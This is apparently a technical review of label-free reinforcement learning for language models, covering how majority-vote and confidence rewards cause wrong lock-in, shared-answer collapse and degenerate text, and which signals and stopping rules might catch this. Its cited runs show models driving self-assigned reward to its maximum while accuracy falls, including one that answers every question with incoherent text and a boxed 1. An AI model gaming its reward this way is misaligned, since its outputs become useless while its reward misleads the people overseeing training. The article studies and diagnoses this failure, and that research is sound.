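# Detecting Collapse and Deciding When to Stop in Label-Free Training of Language Models

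## How a model is trained on its own answers, and what can go wrong

Label-free training is reinforcement learning on questions that come without correct answers (labels). A language model answers each question several times, and a program computes the reward from those outputs alone, usually from how much they agree or how confident the model was while writing them. Much of the research uses competition mathematics, where final answers are short strings that a program can easily compare. Accuracy often rises at first and then falls while the reward keeps rising. Without labels, whoever runs the training can't measure that fall and must use other numbers from the run to decide when to stop.

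Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning has an answer key. For each question the model writes a group of responses, called rollouts. A checker gives a rollout 1 if its final answer matches the key and 0 if it does not, and an update to the model's parameters then makes the better-than-average rollouts more probable and the others less. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used update rule, takes "better than average" literally. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey, write the weight on rollout $i$, its advantage, as

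$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is the rollout's reward, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards across all the rollouts for the question. Nothing in the formula depends on where the rewards came from. A trainer can delete the key, put some other source of ones and zeros in its place, and leave the rest of the code alone.

### One step of majority-vote training

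The usual substitute is a vote among the rollouts. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the common setup. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains directly on the test's unlabelled questions. This training raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems.

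For example, a model might produce 8 rollouts for one question, five ending in the answer 12 and three in 15. The most frequent answer, 12, becomes the pseudo-label, the answer that training treats as correct. Rollouts ending in 12 get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each rollout ending in 12 has an advantage of about +0.77 and each ending in 15 has about −1.29. The update makes 12 more probable and 15 less probable, whether or not 12 is right.

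The correct answer determines how many of the eight rewards match those an answer key would have given. If it is 12, all eight match. If it is 15, none do. If it is 20, the five 12s were wrongly rewarded, but the three 15s correctly got 0, so three of the eight match. The share that match is the reward accuracy, and measuring it requires labels.

Zuo and colleagues call the case of the 20 a "Lucky Hit" and use it to explain why their method worked on hard questions at all. On AIME 2024, the vote initially picked the correct label only 37% of the time, yet reward accuracy was 92%. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that the most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of its predictions, and nearly all the others correctly earned 0. When the pseudo-label is wrong, reward accuracy on that question is one minus the share of rollouts that give the pseudo-label, minus the share that give the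 true answer. Training makes the rollouts converge, which lowers this accuracy.

Once all eight rollouts give the same answer, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the question stops contributing to the update. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues developed the same reward at about the same time. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), they conjecture that training on a very small set of questions tends to stabilize because the questions stop contributing in this way.

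Eight votes are also a small sample. Suppose the model answers 12 with probability 0.55 and 15 with probability 0.45. In samples of eight, 15 wins outright 26% of the time and ties with 12 another 26% of the time. With 64 rollouts, 15 still wins about 18% of the time. Zuo and colleagues vote with 64 rollouts and train on 32 of them, while Shafayat and colleagues use 32 for both. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this sampling problem as varying from prompt to prompt, and notes that the field has lacked a formal account of when such labels are reliable.

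### Confidence as the reward

A trainer can also reward the model's confidence instead of taking a vote. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) collects the formulas for such rewards (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). The reward for low token entropy is the negative of the model's uncertainty about the next token, averaged over all positions in the response. Self-certainty is the average distance between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the model's next-token distribution, so sharply peaked predictions get a higher reward. Sequence probability is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the response.

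These rewards don't require a final answer that a program can extract, so they can be used on more tasks, but they don't check whether an answer is correct. He et al. argue that all such rewards, including voting, end up sharpening the model's existing preferences.

### The signals, and what they cost to log

Most label-free signals are by-products of the training step.

| Signal | Definition | Cost of logging |
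|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Share of a question's rollouts that give its most frequent answer, averaged over questions | None beyond the vote; a confidence-reward run has to add answer extraction |
| Token entropy | The model's average uncertainty about the next token | Small: one sum over the vocabulary at each position |
| Within-question answer entropy | Spread of final answers across the rollouts of one question | None beyond the counts used for the vote |
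| Cross-question answer entropy | Spread of final answers across different questions | None beyond a pooled count |
| Answer length | Mean number of tokens in a rollout, reasoning included | None |
| Flip rate | How often a question's majority answer changes from one training step to the next | Stored answers, plus new rollouts where questions do not recur |
| KL divergence | How far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the starting model's | A pass through a frozen copy of the starting model |
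| Held-out self-consistency | Agreement rate on unlabelled questions outside the training set | New rollouts at every check |

Zuo and colleagues call the agreement rate the "majority ratio", and *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "match rate". Under majority voting, it is also the mean reward. In the example, five of the eight rollouts agree, so the mean reward is five eighths. A rising agreement curve in such a run is therefore evidence that the optimiser works, but of little else.

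Lin et al. define a question's flip rate as the fraction of the last $W$ training steps at which its pseudo-label differed from the one at the step before. If the majority answer ran 12, 12, 15, 12, 12, it changed at two of the last four steps, so the flip rate is 0.5. The rate is easy to compute on a benchmark of a few dozen questions that the model sees repeatedly, but harder on a large training set. He et al. train on DAPO-17k, a collection of about 17,000 mathematics problems, in batches of 64, so a question comes up once in roughly 270 steps and has no pseudo-label from the previous step to compare with. The trainer would have to set aside some questions and keep sampling them. With few rollouts, some flips are also just noise, as in the 0.55 against 0.45 case.

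KL divergence is the log-ratio of the current model's probability of a response to the starting model's, averaged over questions and rollouts. Shafayat and colleagues include a small KL penalty in their training loss, so they already compute this value. He and colleagues' default configuration has no such penalty, so computing it requires an extra pass through the starting model. Shafayat and colleagues also average over tokens, while He and colleagues' formula covers whole responses, so values from the two papers are not directly comparable.

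Held-out self-consistency takes the most compute of these checks. Checking 200 questions with 8 rollouts each requires 1,600 responses, about three times as many as a single training step generates in the work by He and colleagues.

Papers often write just "entropy" for any of the three entropies, which need to be distinguished because they can move in opposite directions. Token entropy concerns the wording, while the two answer entropies concern only the final answer. In the 12-and-15 example, the within-question answer entropy is 0.95 bits, and it reaches zero when all eight rollouts agree. Suppose the rollouts agree completely on each of four questions. If the four answers are 12, 7, 30 and 4, the cross-question answer entropy is 2 bits. If all four answers are 1, it is zero. The agreement rate and the mean reward are 100% in both cases.

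Token entropy can diverge from both answer entropies. He and colleagues saw it fall faster under majority voting than under training with an answer key. Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs of a collapsed model and found nearly random, high-entropy tokens followed by the same template answer to almost any question, so both answer entropies must have been close to zero.

Cross-question entropy computed over all rollouts also includes the spread of answers within each question. It can therefore fall simply because the model is settling on one answer per question, even if those answers differ across questions. Counting only the majority answer for each question avoids this.

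### Three failures

Collapse means a lasting fall in true accuracy while the self-assigned reward stays high or rises. Three problems that can arise in such training are worth separating, because a signal that detects one can miss another.

In wrong lock-in, the model settles on a wrong answer to a single question, and later training does not undo it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cycle in which a false but popular answer earns the reward and its share of the vote grows over the rounds. If 15 was correct in the example, each update makes it rarer, until no rollout contains it and training can no longer reinforce it.

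Lock-in does not have to lower average accuracy. For example, a model might answer each of 100 questions eight times, with the votes split five to three between the right answer and one wrong answer. If the right answer leads on 60 questions and trails on 40, 52.5% of rollouts are correct at the start. If the model then locks onto the leading answer to every question, accuracy rises to 60%, but the model now always gets the other 40 questions wrong. If the right answer instead leads on 40 questions and trails on 60, accuracy falls from 47.5% to 40%. In both cases, the agreement rate rises from 62.5% to 100%.

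In shared-answer collapse, the model gives nearly the same final answer to every question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this is an optimal solution to the majority-vote objective. If every rollout for every question ends in the same number, agreement is perfect, and the model receives as much reward as if it had answered everything correctly. They conjecture that a large training set, by steadily supplying new questions, pushes the model towards the constant answer because giving that answer is easier to learn than the mathematics.

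A person can easily spot degenerate text, which is either very short or repetitive. Each form results from how a particular reward is calculated, according to He and colleagues. The probability of a sequence is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks with every token. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, and a hundred give 0.00003. Rewarding sequence probability therefore made the model's answers too short. Rewarding low average token entropy encourages longer answers instead. Repeated text is highly predictable, so padding a response with it lowers the average, and the models trained on entropy rewards did pad their responses.

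*Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that some training runs without ground-truth labels ended similarly, with the model producing little or no response and no reasoning. The runs went from stable to failed quickly, which matters for anyone who saves a checkpoint (a copy of the model's parameters) only every few hundred steps.

The failures can also come together, as in the collapsed model with its random tokens and template answer.

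### The stopping problem

Write $a_t$ for the model's true accuracy at step $t$ on a stated test set, and $s_1,\dots,s_t$ for the label-free signals up to that step. A stopping rule has only $s_1,\dots,s_t$ as input. At each step its output is either "continue" or a checkpoint $c \le t$ to keep. It has no access to $a_t$, and none to later signals, although a reader looking at the finished plot in a paper has both. The accuracy peak is the step at which $a_t$ is highest. Stopping loss is the accuracy at the peak minus the accuracy at the step where the rule stops training:

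$$L = \max_t a_t - a_c$$

Here $c$ is the stopping step unless the rule goes back to an earlier checkpoint. A rule that keeps a model at 43% in a run that peaked at 45% has lost 2 points, whether it stopped too early or too late. Computing this loss requires training past the stopping point to find the peak. The result is more reliable with a large test set, because on 30 questions each question counts for 3.3 points, and the highest of many noisy measurements overstates the true peak.

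A useful signal is either a peak marker or an alarm. A peak marker changes recognisably at or shortly before the point where accuracy peaks, early enough to act on. An alarm goes off only once accuracy is falling. It is still useful if the fall is slow or if the trainer has kept old checkpoints, but it doesn't show which checkpoint to return to.

In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero, a method in which a model also writes its own training questions, for 15 rounds. Accuracy peaked at round 4, and they date the start of the decline to round 9. Policy entropy, reward variance and two measures of text diversity fluctuated throughout and gave no warning. Their own signal uses a small language model fitted to the previous round's questions and answers. It is the difference between how well that model predicts the new round's text and how well it predicts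 the previous round's. This difference reached zero at round 3, one round before the peak. They report the same pattern in five other methods. An alarm at round 9 would have come five rounds after the peak, though the delay would have mattered little if accuracy had stayed on a plateau in between.

Ordinary early stopping does not face this difficulty because it uses labels. In supervised learning, it relies on validation loss or accuracy, as *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) notes. Some research on label-free training also uses labels to decide when to stop. In the experiments of *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026), every unsupervised method eventually collapsed on the validation set. If a run had improved on the base model, the team stopped it at its peak validation accuracy. This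 guarantees that no validation accuracy is lost by stopping too early or too late, so a user without labels should expect somewhat worse results. Zuo and colleagues list three label-free metrics (entropy, majority-vote reward and majority ratio) as aids for choosing the best checkpoint, but their appendix gives no rule for making that choice.

To test a label-free signal, researchers use questions with known answers but withhold the labels from training. He et al., for example, compute the reward from the vote alone and log reward accuracy separately, so that they can later compare the label-free curves with the true ones. A threshold chosen after looking at the accuracy curve depends on the labels, even if the rule built on it doesn't use them directly. For a fair test, researchers must therefore set the rule on some runs and evaluate it on others.

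## What mathematical analysis says the signals can reveal

Some limits on label-free signals follow from how the reward works and hold for any model. In the simplest setting, a model trains repeatedly on a single question and is rewarded for matching its own majority vote.

### Sharpening towards the starting majority

For this setting, He and colleagues prove that the model ends up always giving the answer that led the vote at the start. They treat each update as a trade-off between a higher expected reward and a penalty for moving away from a reference model. KL divergence measures the move, and a constant $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. For a fixed reward $r$, the best compromise multiplies the reference probability of every response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Majority voting sets $r$ to 1 or 0. If $p$ is the probability of the majority answer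 before the update, its probability afterwards is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

The odds $p/(1-p)$ grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ at each step. With $\beta = 1$, a majority at 0.55 rises to 0.77, then 0.90, then 0.96.

A real gradient update covers only part of the distance to $p'$, so the theorem needs two assumptions:

- The majority answer never changes.
- Every update raises its probability.

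The proof also requires every update to cover at least some fixed fraction of the distance to $p'$. Otherwise $p$ could keep rising without ever reaching 1, as in the sequence 0.60, 0.65, 0.675 and so on, which never passes 0.70. Under these assumptions, $p$ converges to 1. As $p$ nears 1, the remaining gap shrinks by a roughly constant factor per update. The theorem gives this factor as $e^{-1/\beta}$, but that holds only if each update goes all the way to $p'$, and real updates are slower. One inequality in the published proof is also too strong when the gap is wide, but the result still holds because the gap never exceeds its starting size.

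In this derivation, the reference model is reset to the current model at every step, so the penalty limits the size of each step but not the total distance from the starting model. A penalty against the starting model would stop $p$ at the first $p'$, which is 0.77 in the example. With a small $\beta$ such as 0.01, even the first $p'$ is indistinguishable from 1.

As a check, He and colleagues trained on four problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one at a time and with 1,024 rollouts per step. The leading answers began with 7% to 15% of the votes. By step 50 they had at least 98.5%, and the leading answer had not changed on any of the problems. This is good support for the theorem in its own setting, but their ordinary runs use 8 rollouts. A sample that small often picks the less likely answer when the lead is narrow, so it is safe to assume a stable majority only when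 the lead is wide.

The case for confidence rewards is weaker. He and colleagues offer what they call a proof sketch for rewards that rise with the model's own probability for a response, such as sequence probability. The more probable of two responses earns more, and the best compromise multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward. This widens the gap in probability, which in turn widens the gap in reward. The argument doesn't cover self-certainty, because a very improbable response can also have high self-certainty. Sequence probability also favours individual responses rather than answers, so if a model reaches 12 through many different phrasings but 15 mostly through one, training on sequence probability could favour 15 even though 12 wins the vote.

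Suppose now that the theorem's assumptions hold for every question in a training set. The path of each signal is then easy to work out:

- The agreement rate goes to 100%, and within-question answer entropy goes to zero.
- The flip rate is zero throughout, because no majority changes.
- Cross-question answer entropy, counted over majority answers, stays exactly where it started.
- KL divergence from the starting model ends at $-\ln p_0$ for each question, where $p_0$ is the majority's starting probability. A majority that began at 0.55 contributes 0.60, and one that began at 0.80 contributes 0.22.
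- Token entropy has no fixed end point. Responses that lead to the majority answer keep their relative probabilities, so the wording can stay varied after the answer has settled.

None of these values depends on which answers are right, whereas accuracy on the training questions ends at the share of questions whose majority answer was right at the start of training.

### The same votes with two answer keys

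Suppose there are 100 questions, each with two competing answers. On 60 of them, the majority answer is right and has probability 0.80. On the other 40, it is wrong and has probability 0.55, so the right answer has probability 0.45. At the start, agreement is 0.70 and accuracy is 0.66.

The wide leads settle first. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, calculates the average push that one update gives to a question's log-odds, $\ln[p/(1-p)]$, when three rollouts vote between two answers. Three votes for the answer with probability $p$ contribute $p^3(1-p)$ and three for its rival contribute $-(1-p)^3p$. The contributions from split votes cancel. What remains is the drift

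$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

This calculation assumes a plain update rule that uses the raw reward. It gives a drift of 0.096 at $p = 0.80$ and 0.025 at $p = 0.55$. Under GRPO, only split votes contribute to the drift, but the formula is the same up to a factor of $\sqrt{2}$.

The table follows the 100 questions through training and adds a second version of the example, in which the 40 narrow majorities are right.

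| Stage | Agreement in both versions | Accuracy if the narrow majorities are wrong | Accuracy if the narrow majorities are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Wide leads settled | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| All questions settled | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The middle row is a simplification, because in practice the narrow leads start to grow before the wide ones have finished growing. Applying the drift formula continuously still produces a rise and fall in accuracy, but a shallower one. When the narrow majorities are wrong, accuracy rises from 0.66 to about 0.68, at an agreement of about 0.77, and then falls to 0.60.

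A rule based only on votes has the same input in both versions, so it must stop at the same point. Stopping once the wide leads have settled loses 18 points if the narrow majorities are right, and training to the end loses 18 points if they are wrong. Each choice loses nothing in the other case. Choosing between the two stopping points with a fair coin gives an expected loss of 9 points in either version, the lowest that any rule based only on votes can guarantee. More rollouts or more frequent checks would not help, since the votes are already known exactly.

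The argument also applies to signals other than votes. If two people marked the same training run with different answer keys, every label-free signal, including token entropy and answer length, would be identical for both. Each mathematics question actually has only one correct answer, and a model's outputs may well carry information about it. But a stopping rule can use that information only by assuming how outputs relate to correctness.

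### Assumptions that break the tie

How much of an assumption is needed? Let $c$ be the share of unsettled questions whose majority is right, $p$ the majority's share of the votes, and $q$ the right answer's share on questions where the majority is wrong. Before these questions settle, their accuracy is $cp + (1-c)q$. Afterwards it is $c$. The change is

$$c(1-p) - (1-c)q$$

With only two possible answers, $q = 1-p$, and accuracy rises exactly when $c$ is above one half. So a trainer who knew that most narrow majorities were right could safely continue, at least as far as these questions are concerned. When wrong answers are scattered, a smaller $c$ is enough. If the majority has 30% of the votes and the right answer has 5%, settling on the majority raises accuracy even when one majority in ten is right, although the model then stops giving the right answer to the other nine questions.

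One way to judge $c$ is to assume that vote share tracks correctness closely enough for narrow majorities to be right more often than not. That is plausible on easy material, but *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty, so the assumption can hold on one benchmark and fail on a harder one even when the vote shares look much the same. Labeling a sample of the questions with narrow majorities gives a direct estimate of $c$. An outside check can also provide information about $c$. The same paper weights votes by the result of a verification step, which changes some of the majorities. The weighted count contains information that the raw count lacks, provided that the verifier's errors differ from the model's.

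The reasoning text is another possible source of information. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) splits responses into steps and computes how probable the model finds each candidate answer at each step. On MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and MMLU, a general-knowledge one, correct responses moved towards their final answer early and stayed there, while incorrect ones wavered for longer. If this pattern also held for the 40 narrow questions, the text would help to tell the two versions apart even though the votes could not. However, discovering the pattern required labels, so a rule based on it brings in label information from other questions. The pattern may also not survive training, because a model that has settled firmly on a wrong answer may no longer waver before reaching it.

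### When questions influence one another

The sharpening theorem can't explain the worst collapses, in which training accuracy falls almost to zero. If the majority answer is right on 60 of 100 questions at the start and never changes on any of them, training accuracy ends at 60%. Accuracy can peak above that during training, but it can't approach zero unless wrong answers replace correct majority answers.

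He and colleagues collected 8 rollouts on each of 1,024 questions, computed the majority rewards once, and made 1,024 updates with those rewards held fixed. The reward reached 1.0, as the theory predicts, and accuracy on three competition benchmarks dropped to zero. They present this as confirmation that training can reach the predicted end point, and it does confirm the prediction about the reward. But the theorem does not explain the drop in accuracy, because it covers questions trained one at a time and the benchmark questions were not in the training set. The drop must have come through the parameters that all questions share.

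The reward does not prevent such damage, because a model that gives the same answer to every question receives the maximum reward. Zhang and colleagues give the example of answering "0" to every mathematics problem. This does not explain how training moves from each question's starting majority answer to one answer shared across questions, since training on any question alone would settle on its own majority.

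Ding explains it with a model of $N$ questions, each with the possible answers + and −. The log-odds of + on question $i$ are

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

Here $u_i$ is a parameter that affects only this question, $v$ is one that affects all of them, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared effect. In a language model, $v$ might be a bias towards short answers, a habit of format or a favourite number. Each $u_i$ receives only a $1/N$ share of the training signal, whereas $v$ collects it from every question. On average, the log-odds move at the rate

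$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\langle F\rangle$ the drift averaged over questions. If the model leans to + on half the questions and equally strongly to − on the rest, the average is zero and each question sharpens as though it were alone.

A small push common to all questions upsets this balance. Suppose there are two questions, and + has probability 0.60 on one and 0.40 on the other. Their drifts are +0.048 and −0.048, which cancel. Raising both log-odds by 0.2 changes the probabilities to about 0.65 and 0.45, and the drifts to +0.067 and −0.025. The first drift is larger because the probability moved away from 0.5, and the second is smaller in size because the probability moved closer to 0.5. The sum of the drifts is now positive, so the shared parameter moves further towards + and the push grows.

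The effect reverses for questions the model answers confidently. Starting from probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the same common push gives drifts of +0.036 and −0.050, whose sum opposes the push. The effect changes direction where the drift is largest in magnitude, which is at probabilities of 0.21 and 0.79 with three votes per question. Questions between these values amplify a common push, and the rest damp it.

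### The critical number of questions

Amplification alone does not cause collapse, because the questions keep sharpening and eventually leave the unstable range. What matters is how far the common push grows before they do. Let every question start with a lead of $a$ in log-odds, half of them towards each answer, and let $w$ be a small common shift. The lead grows at the rate $(\eta/N)F(a)$ and the shift at the rate $\eta\lambda^2F'(a)w$, where $F'$ is the slope of the drift. Dividing one rate by the other removes time:

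$$\frac{d\ln w}{da} = \lambda^2 N\,\frac{F'(a)}{F(a)}$$

Adding this up from the starting lead to the edge of the unstable range gives a total amplification, on a logarithmic scale, of $\lambda^2 N\ln[F^*/F(a)]$. Here $F^* \approx 0.096$ is the drift at the edge. If random variation in sampling starts the shift at size $\delta$, it becomes large enough to overturn majorities when the number of questions passes roughly

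$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln[F^*/F(a)]}$$

Doubling the number of questions makes each one settle half as fast on its own but doesn't change the speed of the shared shift, so the shift has twice as long to grow. This would explain why He and colleagues found that small training sets stayed stable and large ones did not. The formula also implies that a less confident starting model collapses with fewer questions. As the starting lead approaches the edge of the range, $F(a)$ approaches $F^*$, the logarithm goes to zero, and the critical number grows without limit.

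For $\lambda = 0.1$ and a lead of 0.5 (a majority at 0.62), the logarithm in the denominator is 0.51 and $N_c$ is about 195 times $\ln(1/\delta)$. In Ding's simulations, the threshold was 536 questions. A value of $\delta$ near 0.02 would fit, once a constant that the short formula omits is included. But Ding inferred that value from the simulations, so the agreement at this one setting proves little unless the same critical amplification also works at other settings.

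The prediction held fairly well in simulations that used random batches, actual sampling and majority votes, with 80% of the starting majorities correct. The threshold fell from 5,750 questions to 60 as the shared strength $\lambda$ rose from 0.035 to 0.28, and it rose from 189 to 8,740 as the starting lead rose from 0.15 to 1.1. But the critical amplification stayed between 2.1 and 3.6 across these twelve sweeps. A sixteenfold change in batch size only about doubled the threshold. When all questions started outside the unstable range, none changed its answer, even in runs ten times the usual length.

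The runs close to the threshold are the most instructive for someone watching the signals. With 584 questions and identical settings, sampling noise alone determined which runs collapsed. The outcome was decided within about the first 100 of 300 passes through the data. The majority-vote reward rose on both sides of the threshold. It rose somewhat faster above the threshold, but a trainer could not interpret that speed without a matching healthy run for comparison.

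### Tests in a small Transformer

The simulations include the shared parameter by design. To test whether real networks behave the same way, Ding trained a two-layer Transformer, a very small network of the type used in language models, to determine whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. The network trained briefly with labels, then continued training on its own majority votes.

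In runs that collapsed, the reward reached at least 0.999 while accuracy on held-out inputs fell to chance, because the network gave the same answer to everything. One network that started at 82% accuracy collapsed in none of six runs with 16 training questions and in all six with 512 or more. Collapses also became more common when Ding made the same network less certain by raising the sampling temperature, which spreads its answers more evenly. They rose from 29 of 42 runs to 34 and then 37.

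The strongest evidence for the mechanism comes from an experiment that changed the network's output. Swapping the two halves of the input always reverses the correct answer, so Ding had the network process both orders and subtract one result from the other. This cancels any shared direction, meaning anything that pushes all outputs the same way. None of the 168 runs without a shared direction collapsed, including those that started from very uncertain networks. Adding an adjustable common bias brought the failure back, and once the bias was about as strong as a question's effect on itself, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. Because the experiment directly removed and restored the shared direction, the results are hard to explain unless that direction causes the collapse.

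The theory is less reliable as a guarantee of safety. One unmodified network started out so confident that the formula predicted almost no growth of a common shift, yet it collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding also used the initial network's gradients to forecast collapse, as *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) does to forecast the lock-in of single questions, but Ding's forecasts were too low.

Real networks also have a protective effect that the simplest version of the mathematical model omits. Sharpening one question can make the network more confident in its existing answers to others, so those questions leave the unstable range sooner. In Ding's simulations, a strong enough protective effect prevented collapse with up to 32,768 questions, the largest number tried. Ding tested no pretrained model, so it is an open question which of the two influences dominates in a large language model.

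*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, 2026) provides some indirect evidence from five pretrained models, in which Wilson measured the gradients of individual responses. At practical batch sizes, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. This supports Ding's premise that the influence of other questions matters, and it counts against a theory that treats each question alone. But Wilson also found that the errors in majority labels pointed in no common direction and were as unrelated to one another as errors from random rewards. Within measurement error, the majority-vote update pointed in the same direction as an update with true labels.

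That looks like evidence against a shared push. Both results can be right, because Ding's instability starts from a shift too small to matter and grows large only later. Wilson found the match at every checkpoint examined but describes it as local, and training with true labels still gave the better final result. Repeating the measurement as a run passes its accuracy peak would show whether the errors begin to align.

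### What cross-question answer entropy can expose

Cross-question answer entropy, counted over majority answers, can reveal that a model is giving many questions the same answer, but not that it has locked onto distinct wrong answers. Suppose the 100 questions in the earlier example have 100 different majority answers. The entropy is then $\log_2 100$, or 6.64 bits. If the model locks onto wrong answers to 40 questions and all 100 answers still differ, the entropy is the same as if every answer were right. If instead the majorities on 30 questions move to a single new answer, the entropy drops to 5.17 bits.

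Entropy is much less sensitive to collapse when there are few possible answers. Ding counts a two-answer run as collapsed when more than 75% of questions have the same majority answer. At exactly 75%, the entropy is still 0.81 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. For multiple-choice questions, the answer shares themselves are therefore more useful to track. Correct answers can also be unevenly distributed, so the same questions at the start of training are a better baseline than an even split.

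Because falling entropy can be a sign of collapse, Ding tested a bonus that rewards the model for keeping entropy high by balancing its answers across each batch. According to the mathematical analysis, a bonus weight above 0.5 should damp the common shift at any level of confidence. In the simulations, no run with a weight of 0.5 or more collapsed, and accuracy stayed at the level ordinary sharpening would have produced.

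In the Transformer, 7 of 8 runs without the bonus collapsed onto one answer. With a bonus weight of 0.5 or more, none of 24 runs collapsed, but accuracy on held-out inputs was still close to chance. The networks had become confident in a balanced rule unrelated to the task, and no simple feature of the input matched their answers more than 58% of the time. Ding attributes this to the many shared directions in a network. A push towards + on half the inputs and − on the other half keeps the totals even, and if the split is unrelated to the correct answers, such a push can grow in the same way as a push towards the same answer on every input. In this explanation, the bonus blocked the strongest direction, and the next strongest grew instead.

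None of the checks on final answers discussed so far would detect this failure, because agreement was high and the answers were balanced. But accuracy fell from 82% to near 50%, so the network's preferred answer must have changed on roughly 30% of inputs or more.

The same counting gives a general limit on undetected damage. Compare a fixed set of questions at two steps $s$ and $t$. Let $D$ be the share whose majority answer differs between the two steps, and let $g_s$ and $g_t$ be the agreement rates. A majority can go from right to wrong only by changing, and only the rollouts outside the majority can make sampled accuracy differ from majority accuracy. Therefore

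$$a_s - a_t \le D + (1-g_s) + (1-g_t)$$

where $a$ is the accuracy of the sampled answers to those questions. In the example with wrong narrow majorities, no majority changes and agreement goes from 0.82 to 1.00 while accuracy falls from 0.78 to 0.60. The bound is 0.18, which is exactly the loss. It needs no labels and no assumption about the model, only stored answers to the same questions. But it has no sign. With right narrow majorities the bound is also 0.18, and accuracy rises by that amount.

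## Training runs checked against hidden labels: agreement and drift

Nobody knows how strongly questions influence one another in a real language model, or how many narrow majorities are right, so only experiments can show how agreement and KL divergence behave around the accuracy peak. Two teams ran majority-vote training past that peak while logging true accuracy. One saw a sudden collapse and the other a slower decline, so a stopping rule has to work for both.

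### A sudden collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO with 32 rollouts per question. They used RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which subtracts the average reward of the other 31 rollouts from each rollout's reward. If 20 of the 32 agree, each of those 20 has an advantage of 1 − 19/31, or 0.39, and each of the other 12 has −20/31, or −0.65. They measured accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, three sets of questions from American mathematics competitions that were kept out of training, and averaged over 32 responses per question.

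At first the label-free run kept up with a second run that used true answers. Its accuracy peaked at about 400 to 600 steps and later dropped abruptly on all three test sets, while the run with true answers kept improving. Agreement and KL divergence both jumped when accuracy dropped. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on each test set, so the turning point seems to depend more on the model's state than on the choice of test questions.

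The team also read the model's outputs after 1,200 steps and found that it answered every question with incoherent text and a boxed 1. Agreement jumped because all rollouts ended in the same number, and KL divergence jumped at the same time because the starting model would almost never have produced that text. In ordinary sharpening, the rollouts also come to agree, but on responses that the starting model already gave fairly often, so the drift is smaller.

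Cross-question answer entropy would have shown this collapse immediately. For deciding when to stop, it would be more useful to know whether this entropy starts to fall before accuracy drops. A trainer could find out by logging the majority answers at every step.

The later of the paper's two versions adds synthetic reasoning tasks and reports that early training improved the majority votes as well as the individual answers. Sharpening alone can't explain this, because the convergence theorem of He and colleagues assumes that no majority changes. Some majorities must have changed from wrong to right, presumably because training on some questions helped with others. Ding attributes collapse to this influence between questions, but it may also account for part of the early gain.

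In another experiment, Shafayat and colleagues computed the pseudo-labels once, from the base model, and kept them for the whole run. Training was much more stable, and accuracy was comparable. A model that answers 1 to every question gets almost no reward against stored labels, so training does not push it toward that behavior. Stored labels do not prevent collapse in every set-up, though. In the run described earlier in which He and colleagues froze the rewards, benchmark accuracy still fell to zero.

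A trainer could also use the stored labels to monitor an ordinary run. Agreement among the current rollouts rises both when the model sharpens and when it moves towards one shared answer. Agreement with the starting model's majority answers rises when the model sharpens but falls when it moves towards one shared answer. It would also fall if the model corrected many of its early mistakes, so the trainer would still need to look at the new answers.

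### A slower decline

He and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on DAPO-17k with 8 rollouts per question. Early in training, training with majority voting matched or beat training with true answers on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. After that, agreement kept rising while reward accuracy and benchmark accuracy fell.

The published curves cover 260 steps, about one pass through the data. Agreement stayed below 0.6 throughout, so on average more than three of the model's eight rollouts still differed from the majority answer while the model was getting worse.

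The exact step at which accuracy peaks is hard to determine in this run, and the direction of the curves is more reliable. Accuracy on AIME 2024 stayed below 12%, or fewer than four of its 30 questions, and was even lower on AIME 2025. AMC 2023 is easier for the model, with accuracy between roughly 20% and 40%, but it has only 40 questions. Averaging over 32 responses removes much of the sampling noise, but 40 questions are still too few to represent competition mathematics in general.

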